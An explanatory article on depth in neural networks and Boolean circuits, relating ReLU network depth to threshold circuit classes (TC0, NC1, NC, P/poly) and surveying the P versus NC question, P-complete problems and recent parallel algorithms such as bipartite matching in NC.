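# Depth in neural networks and the P versus NC question

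## Circuits, neural networks and what depth measures

Depth is the number of steps in a computation that must happen one after another, no matter how many processors are available. In an artificial neural network, a program that passes numbers through successive layers of simple units called neurons, depth is the number of layers on the longest path from input to output. Machine learning theorists ask whether some functions that a small deep network can compute would require an enormous shallow one. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time, memory or hardware needed to solve them, have asked the same thing about logic circuits since the 1980s. Their largest question of this kind, P versus NC, is whether many processors working together can solve very quickly every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. It remains open.

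### Gates and neurons

A gate takes one or more bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A two-input XOR gate outputs 1 when the inputs differ. A Boolean circuit consists of gates connected by wires with no loops, so signals run only from the inputs towards the output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. If the gates are arranged in layers, the width is the number of gates in the largest layer.

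A threshold gate is more powerful than an AND or OR gate. It multiplies each input bit by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 when the sum reaches a set threshold. If every weight is 1, a threshold of 1 gives OR, a threshold equal to the number of inputs gives AND, and a threshold just over half the number of inputs gives a majority vote. A threshold gate is also a crude neuron that can only be on or off. According to *Perfect diffusion is TC^0* (2025), theorists introduced the class of constant-depth threshold circuits in the 1980s as a model of neural networks.

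Neurons in modern networks usually have graded outputs. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant and outputs max(0, z). The final layer of a ReLU network only takes a weighted sum. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) includes that layer in the depth, so depth is the number of hidden layers plus one. A depth-2 network with two hidden neurons can compute the XOR of bits x and y as max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1), which equals 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

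### Why depth is parallel time

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Seven two-input XOR gates can compute the parity of 8 bits, and they can be wired in a chain or a tree. In a chain, the first gate combines bits 1 and 2, the next combines that result with bit 3, and so on to bit 8, which gives depth 7. In a tree, four gates combine the bits in pairs, two gates combine the four results, and one gate combines the last two, which gives depth 3.

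Both circuits have size 7, so a single processor that evaluates one gate per step needs 7 steps for either. Four processors finish the tree in 3 steps, but they are no faster than one on the chain, because each gate needs the result of the one before it. With a million input bits and enough processors, the chain takes 999,999 steps and the tree takes 20.

In general, a circuit of size S and depth D takes at most S/p + D steps on p processors, because a level with s gates takes at most s/p + 1 steps and these bounds add up over the D levels. Adding processors reduces S/p, the total work divided among them, but not D.

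No circuit of two-input gates can compute the parity of 8 bits in less depth than the tree. A gate at depth d can depend on at most 2^d input bits, and parity depends on all 8, so the depth must be at least 3. Threshold gates can compute it in depth 2, because each takes any number of inputs. The first layer has 8 of them, and gate number k outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones. A last threshold gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates, subtracts those of the even-numbered gates, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. With five 1s in the string the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0. This circuit has 9 gates, and the same construction works for n bits in depth 2 with n + 1 gates. The depth needed to compute a function therefore depends on which gates are allowed.

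### The ladder of classes

To compare problems rather than single circuits, complexity theorists study how size and depth grow with the input length n. Size is polynomial if it is bounded by a fixed power of n, and depth is polylogarithmic if it is bounded by a fixed power of log n. The table lists the relevant classes, each containing the one above it. Every circuit class in the table allows only polynomial size.

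| Class | What solves its problems | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | Constant depth; threshold gates | Parity; multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n; two-input gates | Evaluating a logical formula |
| NC | Polylogarithmic depth; two-input gates | The determinant of a matrix |
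| P | An ordinary sequential program running in polynomial time | Evaluating a circuit |

Binary addition takes only constant depth, which is surprising because the schoolbook method works through the columns one at a time, from right to left, to track the carries. A carry enters a column exactly when some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one 1. An AND gate can check this for each candidate column, and one OR gate can combine the results.

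A logical formula is an expression such as (x AND y) OR (NOT z), in which each intermediate result feeds exactly one later gate. In a general circuit, a gate's result may feed many others. This reuse is the only difference between the NC1 example and the P example, and it seems to make evaluation much harder to parallelize. A formula can be evaluated in logarithmic depth, but nobody has found a way to evaluate an arbitrary circuit in parallel that is much faster than working through it level by level.

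The determinant of a square matrix is a number that shows whether the corresponding system of linear equations has a unique solution. The textbook method, Gaussian elimination, clears one column at a time. Berkowitz's algorithm instead uses only additions and multiplications. Any polynomial-size circuit of these operations that computes a polynomial of moderate degree can be converted to one of depth proportional to (log n)². The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the conversion in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. For a matrix of integers, replacing each addition and multiplication with a small Boolean circuit keeps the depth polylogarithmic.

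AC0 is known to be strictly smaller than TC0, because TC0 contains parity and AC0 does not. None of the inclusions from TC0 through NC1 to P is known to be strict (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022). Most researchers believe that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it (*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, 2026). As far as anyone knows, polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth could solve every problem in P.

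P versus NC remained open after a major result in November 2026, when Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity explains why the result does not carry over to the ordinary classes. Arithmetic circuits could be much weaker than circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, so a limit on arithmetic circuits need not apply to the others.

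Reading the table requires distinguishing uniform from nonuniform families of circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one for each n. A family is uniform if a single efficient program, given n, prints out the nth circuit. A nonuniform family needs no such program, and its circuits may be unrelated. This lets nonuniform families solve some problems that no program can. For example, no program can determine, for every n, whether the nth computer program ever stops when run with no input. A nonuniform family can, because the nth circuit need only output one fixed bit, whichever is correct. The statement that NC lies inside P is about uniform families. The nonuniform counterpart of P, written P/poly, consists of everything that polynomial-size circuits of any depth can compute. Lower bounds on circuits usually rule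 out nonuniform families, which is a stronger result than ruling out only uniform ones.

### What a depth separation has to specify

A depth separation is a proof that some function has a small network or circuit at one depth but needs a much larger one at a smaller depth. It depends on four choices, and results that support the slogan "depth helps" can differ on all four.

Proving a depth separation starts with choosing a function that is hard for shallow circuits and easy for deep ones. A counting argument shows that most Boolean functions on n bits need circuits of exponential size at any depth, so they cannot separate shallow circuits from deep ones. Theorists also want an explicit example rather than a proof that one exists.

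With 0/1 inputs, nobody has separated threshold circuits of constant depth from those of polynomial depth. Vardi and Shamir note in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) that Matus Telgarsky proved the corresponding separation for networks on real inputs in 2016, using a function of one variable that zigzags exponentially many times between 0 and 1. With real inputs, one must also specify how the inputs are distributed. Safran cites a result of Hsu and colleagues that if inputs are spread evenly over the cube [−1, 1]^d, where d is the number of input coordinates, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded steepness to any fixed accuracy. A separation for such functions therefore has to use a different distribution or demand finer accuracy.

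Whether a function needs a deep network can depend solely on how accurately it must be computed. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, study a function of n input bits. The ith bit determines whether the ith factor is 1 or the square root of the ith prime, and the output is the product of these factors. A ReLU network of depth n + 1 and constant width computes this exactly, multiplying in one factor per layer. Any network of depth r and width w that computes it exactly must have w^r at least proportional to 2^n, so a network of constant depth needs exponential width. But a constant-depth threshold circuit of size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits of the output.

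In the same example, a network of depth n, one layer fewer, only has to satisfy w^n ≥ c·2^n for some constant c, which a constant width can meet. The theorem therefore gives a strong bound when the depths are far apart but almost none when they differ by one layer. Safran proves a much sharper gap between neighbouring depths. For every fixed k ≥ 2, there is a function that a depth-(k + 1) ReLU network of width proportional to d⁴ computes, while any depth-k network of width up to 2^d/(2d(k − 1)) has an average squared error of at least 1/24. However, the result relies on an input distribution that puts all its weight exponentially far from the origin.

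### Three questions about depth

"Does depth help?" can refer to at least three questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

1. Does one more layer help? This compares depth k with depth k + 1, both fixed as the input grows. For AC0 circuits the answer is yes at every k. Håstad's work of 1986 established the full hierarchy. For threshold circuits even a gap between depth 3 and any larger constant depth is an open problem.
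2. Does logarithmic depth beat constant depth? In the ladder this is TC0 against NC1. On an input of a million bits, log n is about 20, so the comparison is between a fixed number of layers and a number that creeps up by one each time the input doubles.
3. Does polynomial depth beat polylogarithmic depth? For a million bits, (log n)² is about 400, while a chain through the whole input has a million steps. This is P versus NC, and most complexity theorists conjecture that the answer is yes.

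The one-layer question and the logarithmic question are connected in one direction, because a proof that extra layers keep helping threshold circuits at every fixed depth would also prove that TC0 differs from NC1. Any NC1 circuit can be turned into a formula by copying each gate once for every place that uses its result. The number of copies at most doubles with each level, and there are only about c·log n levels for some constant c, so the formula has about n^c symbols. If polynomial-size threshold circuits of some fixed depth D could evaluate formulas, they could therefore solve every problem in NC1. Since NC1 contains TC0, they could also solve every problem in TC0, and layers beyond D would bring no further problems within polynomial size. This is one reason to expect a proof that extra layers keep helping to be hard. Safran's hierarchy has no such consequence, because its hard inputs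 are real vectors of exponential length rather than strings of bits.

As far as anyone knows, settling whether P equals NC would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, or the reverse. A proof that P differs from NC would imply that uniform families of constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) cannot solve every problem in P, but TC0 and NC1 might still coincide. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would leave open whether a depth of (log n)², or some higher power of log n, is enough for every problem in P.

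## Translating neural networks into threshold circuits and back

On Boolean tasks, a ReLU network gains little over a threshold circuit from being able to pass many-digit numbers between layers instead of single bits. A network solves a Boolean task if its inputs are bits and its output exceeds 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is 1. If its weights are fractions with polynomially many bits, some threshold circuit solves the same task with at most a constant factor more depth and a polynomial factor more size. Translating a circuit into a network increases depth and size by even less.

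### From circuit to network

Take a threshold gate with integer weights, and let z be the weighted sum of its input bits minus its threshold. The gate outputs 1 when z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Since z is an integer, it never falls strictly between −1 and 0. Krishnan and Mossel use this fact to replace the gate with two ReLU neurons:

h(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z).

If z is 0 or more, h(z) = (z + 1) − z = 1. If z is −1 or less, both terms are 0.

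The majority of three bits is a threshold gate with weights 1, 1, 1 and threshold 2, so z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. Two ReLU neurons compute the gate as max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z). On the input (1, 0, 1), z = 0 and the output is max(0, 1) − max(0, 0) = 1. On (1, 0, 0), z = −1 and the output is max(0, 0) − max(0, −1) = 0. Both outputs match the majority.

Translating a whole circuit means replacing every gate this way. The subtraction needs no layer of its own, because neurons in the next layer already take a weighted sum. If a later gate multiplies this gate's output by 5, the neurons that replace the later gate multiply the output of the first neuron in the pair by 5 and that of the second by −5. A circuit of depth d and size s becomes a ReLU network with 2s hidden neurons and depth d + 1, where the extra layer does the last subtraction.

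A threshold gate whose real weights have infinitely many digits can be replaced by one with short integer weights that computes the same function. A gate with m binary inputs has only 2^m possible input combinations, and each one puts a linear inequality on the weights. In 1971 Saburo Muroga showed that if any real weights satisfy all the inequalities, then so do some integer weights of O(m log m) bits each. These integers come from a corner of the region that the inequalities define, where each weight is a ratio of determinants of small matrices, and multiplying all the weights by their common denominator makes them integers.

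Gate-by-gate replacement also works for other kinds of circuits. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) apply it to the tropical circuits used in dynamic programming, whose gates add numbers and take minimums or maximums. A ReLU network can compute a minimum, for example, as min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

### From network to circuit

In the other direction, a circuit has to do a neuron's arithmetic on strings of bits. This is simpler with whole numbers, and the network's weights and constants can be converted to whole numbers because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Let Q be a common denominator of all the weights and constants. Multiplying every weight by Q and the constants in layer i by Q^i makes every activation (a neuron's output) in layer i Q^i times its old value. For a network of depth D, comparing the final output with Q^D/2 instead of 1/2 then gives the same answer.

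A neuron multiplies activations by weights, adds up the products, and applies ReLU. TC0 circuits can do each step. The addition is the least obvious, since it may involve thousands of long numbers. To add m numbers in constant depth:

1. Write the numbers in binary under one another and cut the columns into blocks of L columns, where L is log₂ m rounded up.
2. Add up each block separately. Its total is less than 2m², so there is room for one threshold gate per possible value k, which outputs 1 if the total is at least k. Each binary digit of the total is a sum and difference of such gates, as in the depth-2 circuit for parity.
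3. Each total has at most 2L digits, so it spills over into the next block and no further. The totals of the even-numbered blocks therefore fit side by side as one long number, and those of the odd-numbered blocks as another.
4. Add these two numbers, using the constant-depth method for carries.

With 1,024 numbers, the blocks are 10 columns wide and the totals have at most 20 digits.

Multiplying two numbers reduces to this kind of addition. As in the schoolbook method, the circuit writes down one shifted copy of the first number for every 1 in the second, and adds the copies. It sums negative numbers separately and then does one subtraction. To compute ReLU, the circuit checks the sign and replaces every digit with 0 if the number is negative.

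*Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* (Maass, 1997) used constant-depth arithmetic like this to replace networks with digital circuits. *On Computational Limits of FlowAR Models* (2025) counts the steps for a common building block, which has two layers of weights with a ReLU between them and adds the input back at the end. The block takes six rounds of ordinary arithmetic and two rounds of adding many numbers, regardless of layer width.

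The translation would fail if the numbers became too long to write down. Suppose that the activations in one layer have at most B bits and the scaled weights at most b bits. A product then has at most B + b bits. Summing m products and a constant of no greater length adds at most log₂(m + 1) more, and ReLU adds none. Each layer therefore lengthens the numbers by at most b + log₂(m + 1) bits. With 16-bit integer weights and 1,023 inputs per neuron, that is up to 26 bits per layer, or 2,600 bits over 100 layers. If depth, width and weight length are all polynomial, so is the length of every activation. *Deep Neural Networks* (He and Papakonstantinou, 2022) proves a bound of this kind for arbitrary fractional weights.

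For deep networks, this argument depends on ReLU. A neuron that squares its input can double the number of bits, so after 100 layers the number 3 would have more than 2^100 bits. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) shows that for deep networks whose activation function is a fixed polynomial of degree 2 or more, finding one particular bit of a gradient (the derivative that guides training) is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. For ReLU networks, an ordinary computer can find the whole gradient exactly in polynomial time. Rounding every activation to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, also stops the growth for any activation function.

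Translating each layer in turn converts a ReLU network of depth D and polynomial size into a threshold circuit of depth at most cD and polynomial size, for some constant c. The constant doesn't matter when comparing a fixed number of layers with log n layers, but because of it the translation can't settle whether depth k + 1 is more powerful than depth k.

### Which networks match which classes

Both translations preserve polynomial size, so each range of network depth corresponds to a class of circuits. The classes in the table are nonuniform because the network for inputs of length n can have weights unrelated to those of the network for length n + 1.

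| Depth of polynomial-size ReLU networks | Boolean tasks they can solve |
|---|---|
| Constant | TC0 |
| Proportional to (log n)^k | TC^k: threshold circuits of the same depth, up to a constant factor |
| Polylogarithmic | Nonuniform NC |
| Polynomial | P/poly |

*Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (2019) gives an alternative definition of TC0 as the class of functions computed by constant-depth, polynomial-size neural networks whose weights are at most polynomial in n.

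NC allows only two-input gates, whereas a threshold gate may take thousands of inputs. Replacing one threshold gate with two-input gates takes depth proportional to log n, so a threshold circuit of depth (log n)^k becomes an ordinary circuit of depth proportional to (log n)^(k+1). The extra factor of log n does not matter for NC, which allows depth of any fixed power of log n, but it would matter in practice. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) puts the factor at 16 to 20 for inputs of 64,000 to 1 million tokens.

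For the last row, P/poly does not limit depth, but a circuit with polynomially many gates has at most polynomial depth. Polynomial-depth networks can therefore simulate all such circuits.

### Why the question becomes P versus NC

For networks of polynomial size with weights of polynomially many bits, the table implies that polynomial depth solves some Boolean task that polylogarithmic depth does not if and only if P/poly contains a problem outside nonuniform NC. This is true exactly when P itself contains such a problem.

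One half of the proof is immediate. P is contained in P/poly, so polynomial-size networks can solve any problem in P that lies outside nonuniform NC with polynomial depth, but not with polylogarithmic depth.

For the other half, suppose that nonuniform NC contains all of P. Evaluating a circuit from its description is a problem in P, so it would have polynomial-size evaluator circuits of polylogarithmic depth. Any task in P/poly has a polynomial-size circuit C for inputs of length n. Fixing the description of C in an evaluator of the right length, and leaving only the n input bits free, would give a polynomial-size circuit of polylogarithmic depth for the task. Greater depth would therefore not let polynomial-size circuits solve any more tasks.

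Polynomial-depth networks outperform polylogarithmic-depth networks on some Boolean task if and only if P is not contained in nonuniform NC. *Quantum precomputation* (2025) poses the same problem for single circuits, asking whether every circuit of m two-input gates has an equivalent with depth polylogarithmic in m and size polynomial in m. The paper calls this "essentially the NC vs. P question".

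The word "essentially" is needed because the usual P versus NC question concerns uniform circuit families, not nonuniform ones. If P is not contained in nonuniform NC, then P ≠ NC, because nonuniform NC includes everything in uniform NC. The converse might not hold. Conceivably, P ≠ NC and yet every problem in P has shallow circuits, with no efficient program able to produce them. Deep networks would then have no advantage on Boolean tasks, as far as the existence of good weights is concerned.

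The question also has a uniform version, in which a single program using memory proportional to log n must print the network for each n. Under this condition, polynomial-depth networks solve exactly the problems in P and polylogarithmic-depth networks solve exactly those in NC, so the deeper networks solve more problems exactly when P ≠ NC. He and Papakonstantinou prove that ReLU networks solve exactly the problems in P under a looser condition, which allows any polynomial-time program to print the networks.

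In every version, the question is about functions, not the number of layers in a particular network. A thousand-layer network may compute a function that a ten-layer network of similar size could also compute. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) therefore defines a network's depth as the least depth of any polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Finding that minimum is probably intractable, but any such circuit gives an upper bound.

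### Evaluating a network supplied as input

A related problem takes the network itself as part of the input. Given the description of a ReLU network and a string of bits, the task is to decide whether the network's output on that string is above 1/2. This problem is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every problem in P reduces to it by an easily parallelised translation.

Evaluating a polynomial-size ReLU network is in P because a program can compute the layers in order, and the bound on bit lengths keeps every number manageable. The problem is also as hard as any in P, because circuit evaluation, which is P-complete, reduces to it. For bits x and y, x AND y equals ReLU(x + y − 1), NOT x equals ReLU(1 − x), and x OR y equals ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(x + y − 1). Each replacement involves only one gate and its wires, so enough processors can translate the entire circuit at once. A method that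 could evaluate every such network in polylogarithmic time on polynomially many processors would therefore prove that P = NC.

Only depth makes evaluating a neural network hard to parallelize. The TC0 method for multiplying also works when the weights are part of the input, so a threshold circuit can evaluate any supplied network of depth D in depth proportional to D. For constant D, evaluation is in TC0.

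This result does not show that any particular trained network is hard to evaluate in parallel. Engineers who know the network beforehand can take as long as they like to look for a shallower equivalent, whereas a general-purpose evaluator receives the network and its input at the same time.

### Where the translation breaks

The limit on the length of the weights matters, although constant-depth networks do not need it. Maass proved that constant-depth, polynomial-size ReLU networks with arbitrary real weights can solve no Boolean task outside TC0. Muroga's argument does not apply directly, because multiplying weights from successive layers produces nonlinear conditions. Maass first copies neurons until each feeds only one other, then rescales them until every weight between neurons is −1, 0 or 1. The remaining conditions are linear, so Muroga's argument applies. However, the copying can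 turn s neurons into about s^(D−1), which is polynomial for constant D but not when D grows with n.

He and Papakonstantinou show that a ReLU network with weights of unlimited size can compute any function of n bits using a number of neurons proportional to 2^(n/2), each with a constant number of inputs. Most such functions need about 2^n/n two-input gates. For n = 40, ignoring constant factors, that is 1 million neurons against 27 billion gates. The construction cuts the table of all 2^n answers into 2^(n/2) pieces and stores each piece as the digits of one enormous weight. The first half of the input selects a piece. A long chain of neurons then strips off its digits one by one and keeps the digit that the second half of the input specifies. Measuring a network's size by the total number of bits in its weights removes this advantage, and some functions then need a size above 2^(n−1)/n.

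The effect of precision is known more exactly for recurrent networks, which apply the same layer repeatedly. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks with a fixed number of neurons and activations between 0 and 1. In polynomial time, these networks solve exactly the problems in P if their weights are rational, and exactly those in P/poly if their weights can be any real numbers. To reach P/poly, the proof uses a network of roughly 1,000 neurons and encodes a whole circuit family, with one circuit for each input length, in the base-9 digits of a single weight. Unlimited precision here only replaces uniform circuit families with nonuniform ones, because only polynomially many of a weight's digits can affect a polynomial number of steps.

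Other activation functions can be harder to translate. Maass cites a construction by Eduardo Sontag of a smooth, steadily increasing activation function with which two neurons can compute any Boolean function, given large enough weights. For the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks as equivalent to threshold circuits of the same depth, up to a polynomial difference in size. This equivalence requires weights no larger than a polynomial in n and a gap of at least 1/polynomial between the outputs for "yes" and "no". Without those restrictions, nobody has shown that even P/poly contains everything such networks compute. The paper also finds that sigmoid networks can need fewer connections, a difference that the polynomial comparison ignores. A depth-3 sigmoid network can compute parity with a number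 of connections proportional to n, because one neuron can pass on the count of 1s as a single number, while threshold circuits of any constant depth need more connections.

Real-valued inputs break the translation in another way, because a circuit reads a number as a string of digits while a neuron receives it as a single value. Consider the tent map, which sends x to 2x for x from 0 to 1/2 and to 2 − 2x for x from 1/2 to 1. Applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2^(k−1) peaks, which a ReLU network can compute with k hidden layers of two neurons. Telgarsky's depth separation for real inputs uses such zigzags, which much shallower networks of reasonable size cannot approximate closely. If x arrives in binary, a threshold circuit can compute the zigzag by deleting the first k digits after the point and, if the last deleted digit was 1, subtracting what remains from 1. For x = 0.1011 and k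 = 2, this leaves 0.11, or 3/4, and applying the tent map twice to 11/16 also gives 3/4. The circuit's depth does not grow with k, whereas the network needs its layers to extract the later digits from a single number.

The translation works for real-valued outputs if only the first N binary digits are needed and N is polynomial in n, because computing each digit is a Boolean task. It does not cover the function of Krishnan and Mossel that multiplies square roots of primes, because the function's exact values have infinitely many digits.

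## The P versus NC question

The P versus NC question is whether every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. If so, polynomial-size networks can solve the same Boolean tasks with polylogarithmic depth as with polynomial depth.

Complexity theorists also state the question without circuits, using a parallel random-access machine (PRAM), in which many processors work in step and share one memory. NC consists of the yes/no problems that a PRAM can solve in polylogarithmic time with polynomially many processors. The exact rules for reading and writing the shared memory don't affect which problems are in NC, because changing them alters the time by at most a polylogarithmic factor and the number of processors by at most a polynomial one (*Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core*, 2026). Converting a PRAM program into a circuit can change the exponent k in a depth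 of (log n)^k (*Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees*, 2026), but it never takes a problem out of NC.

Stephen Cook named NC "Nick's Class" after Nicholas Pippenger, who studied circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth in the late 1970s. The idea of a hardest problem in P came slightly earlier, when Cook asked in the early 1970s whether very little memory is enough to solve every polynomial-time problem. He found one problem that can be solved with so little memory only if every problem in P can. Richard Ladner showed in 1975 that evaluating a circuit is another such problem. The standard text on the subject, *Limits to Parallel Computation* by Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), lists more than a hundred.

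### Why one fast algorithm would be enough

Circuit evaluation, the P-complete problem from the previous section, is formally called the circuit value problem. Its input lists the gates, the wires between them and the value of every input bit, and the task is to find the circuit's output.

Every problem in P reduces to evaluating a circuit because a circuit can reproduce the run of any polynomial-time program. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time. If a program runs for t steps on this machine, writing out the tape after each step gives a grid of about t × t cells, with one row per step. Each cell's contents depend only on that cell and its two neighbours one step earlier, so one small fixed circuit can compute any cell from the three above it. About t² copies of this circuit, wired together in a grid, reproduce the entire run. A program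 that takes n² steps needs about 10^12 copies for an input of 1,000 bits. The copies are identical and wired in a regular pattern, so enough processors can write down the whole circuit in parallel without running the program.

Suppose a parallel algorithm could evaluate any circuit of size s in time (log s)^k with polynomially many processors. The processors could then solve any problem in P by writing down the grid circuit for the input and evaluating it. The grid has size n^c for some constant c, so the evaluation takes time (c·log n)^k, which is polylogarithmic. A fast parallel algorithm for circuit evaluation would therefore give P = NC. So if P ≠ NC, no P-complete problem has such an algorithm.

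### Sequential-looking problems that are in NC

The fact that a step-by-step procedure solves a problem does not prove that the problem requires one. For example, suppose a table has 1,000 entries, each pointing to another entry by number, and the task is to start at entry 1 and follow 512 pointers. A single processor makes 512 lookups, and each after the first needs the result of the previous one.

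With one processor per entry, following 512 pointers takes 9 rounds. In each round, every processor replaces its pointer with the pointer stored at the entry it points to. After one round every pointer jumps two steps ahead, after two rounds four steps, and after nine rounds 512. This takes 9,000 lookups in total instead of 512. Each lookup takes depth proportional to log n with two-input gates, so the total depth is about (log n)².

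Pointer doubling works because there are few enough positions to compute the jump from each one in advance. If the position is an n-bit number and the rule is to square it modulo a fixed large number, there are up to 2^n positions, too many to store in a table. Repeated squaring is in P, but nobody has proved that it is in NC or that it is P-complete. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed it in 1996 as the basis for time-lock puzzles, which are meant to take a set amount of time to open however many computers work on them.

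A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of states. Three states are enough to find the remainder when a binary number is divided by 3, because reading bit b changes the remainder r to the remainder of 2r + b. The processors can start on the middle of the string without knowing the state there if they treat each bit as a function on all three states. Bit 0 sends the states 0, 1, 2 to 0, 2, 1, and bit 1 sends them to 1, 0, 2. Neighbouring functions can then be combined in pairs. The string 11 sends 0, 1, 2 to 0, 1, 2, and the string 10 sends them to 2, 0, 1. Combining these two shows that 1110, which is 14 in binary, takes state 0 to state 2, the correct remainder. Each round halves the number of functions, so a string of 1,024 bits takes 10 rounds. For any fixed automaton each round has constant depth, so the problem is in NC1.

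The first fast parallel method for the determinant, which Csanky published in 1976, also uses doubling. The processors compute the powers A, A², ..., A^n of the matrix by repeated multiplication and add up the diagonal entries of each power. Newton's identities then give the determinant from these n sums. For a 2 × 2 matrix with sums t₁ and t₂, the determinant is (t₁² − t₂)/2. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has t₁ = 5 and t₂ = 29, so the formula gives the correct determinant, −2.

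Until June 2026 nobody knew whether bipartite matching was in NC. Given n people, n jobs and a list of who can do which job, the task is to decide whether everyone can have a job of their own. Polynomial-time algorithms date from the 1950s, but the fast parallel algorithms found since the 1980s had all needed random bits. One of them, based on an idea of László Lovász, builds a matrix with a random number wherever a person can do a job and 0 everywhere else. If no complete assignment exists, every term in the determinant contains a 0, so the determinant is 0. Otherwise, it is almost certainly not 0. Chatterjee, Ghosh, Gurjar, Raj and Thierauf found a way to do without the random bits. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) calls the problem they solved a central one in parallel algorithms.

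*On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) gave a simpler version of the test. Each person and each job has its own point, and each person gets a set of polynomials that all have a zero of very high order at that person's point. The test is whether one can choose a polynomial from each person's set, not all of them 0, so that for every job, the sum of the polynomials of the people who can do it has a zero of order 2n² at the job's point. Such a choice exists exactly when no complete assignment does.

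Half of the proof counts unknowns and equations. Each person contributes 2n² − 2n + 2 unknown coefficients and each job imposes 2n² linear equations. For n = 10, these are 182 unknowns and 200 equations. If the ten people can only do nine of the jobs between them, there are 1,820 unknowns and 1,800 equations, so a nonzero solution must exist. In the other half, Kopparty and Saraf show that if a nonzero solution and a complete assignment both existed, a polynomial built from the assignment would have more zeros than its degree allows. Deciding whether a complete assignment exists therefore reduces to computing the rank of a matrix, which is in NC.

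That matrix has about n³ rows, compared with n⁵ in the original paper's main construction. For 100 people, ignoring constant factors, this is a million rows instead of 10 billion. NC allows any polynomial number of processors, but theorists work hard to reduce that number. For instance, FOCS's *Accepted Papers* (2026), the programme of a leading theory conference, includes a polylogarithmic-depth algorithm by Kogan and Parter for finding which points of a network can be reached, which is faster than computing every connected pair.

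### Problems that are P-complete

Linear programming is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It has been known to be in P since 1979, and a direct translation from circuits shows that it is P-complete. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes the inequalities z ≤ x, z ≤ y, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x + y − 1. If x and y are bits, the only z that satisfies all four is x AND y. An OR gate becomes z ≥ x, z ≥ y, z ≤ 1 and z ≤ x + y, and a NOT gate becomes z = 1 − x. With the added condition that the final output equals 1, the system has a solution exactly when the circuit outputs 1. As in the translation into ReLU networks, the processors can translate all the gates at once.

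Some greedy procedures are P-complete as well. Suppose a chairman fills a committee by going down a list of candidates and taking each one who does not clash with anyone already chosen. A candidate is chosen exactly when none of the earlier candidates they clash with was. A NOR gate follows the same rule, since it outputs 1 exactly when all its inputs are 0, and any circuit can be built from NOR gates. To evaluate a circuit this way, the chairman lists its input bits and then its gates, and each gate clashes with the gates or bits that feed it. An extra candidate at the top of the list, who clashes with every input bit that is 0, keeps those bits off the committee. The gates chosen are then the ones that output 1. Each gate must be listed after the gates that feed it, and *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* notes that Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo prove that circuit evaluation remains P-complete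 when the gates are given in such an order.

Finding the particular committee that the chairman would choose is P-complete, but Karp and Wigderson showed in 1985 that finding some committee to which nobody can be added without a clash is in NC. A P-completeness proof for one procedure therefore leaves open whether a different procedure could reach the same goal in parallel.

The third standard example is maximum flow. The task is to find how much can flow through a network of pipes from a source to a sink, given the capacity of each pipe. Its difficulty can depend on how large the capacities are. Goldschlager, Shaw and Staples proved it P-complete in 1982, using a translation in which capacities double from gate to gate and so grow exponentially. If every capacity is a whole number bounded by a polynomial in the size of the network, one can replace a pipe of capacity c with c pipes of capacity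 1, and the problem then reduces to bipartite matching. The 2026 result therefore puts this version in NC.

### The evidence that P differs from NC

The main reason to expect P ≠ NC is that nobody has found a fast parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem in fifty years of trying. The general methods for making a circuit shallower also reduce depth far less than P = NC would require.

The best of these methods, due to Paterson and Valiant in 1976, converts any circuit of size s into one of depth proportional to s/log s. Ignoring constant factors, a circuit with a million gates would get a depth of about 50,000. The method cuts the circuit into an early half and a late half. If only a few wires cross the cut, say 10, it makes 2^10 copies of the late half, one for each combination of values those wires could carry. All the copies run at the same time as the early half, whose results then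 select the right copy. If many wires cross, noticeably fewer remain inside the two halves, and the method runs the halves one after the other. It applies the same procedure recursively to each half.

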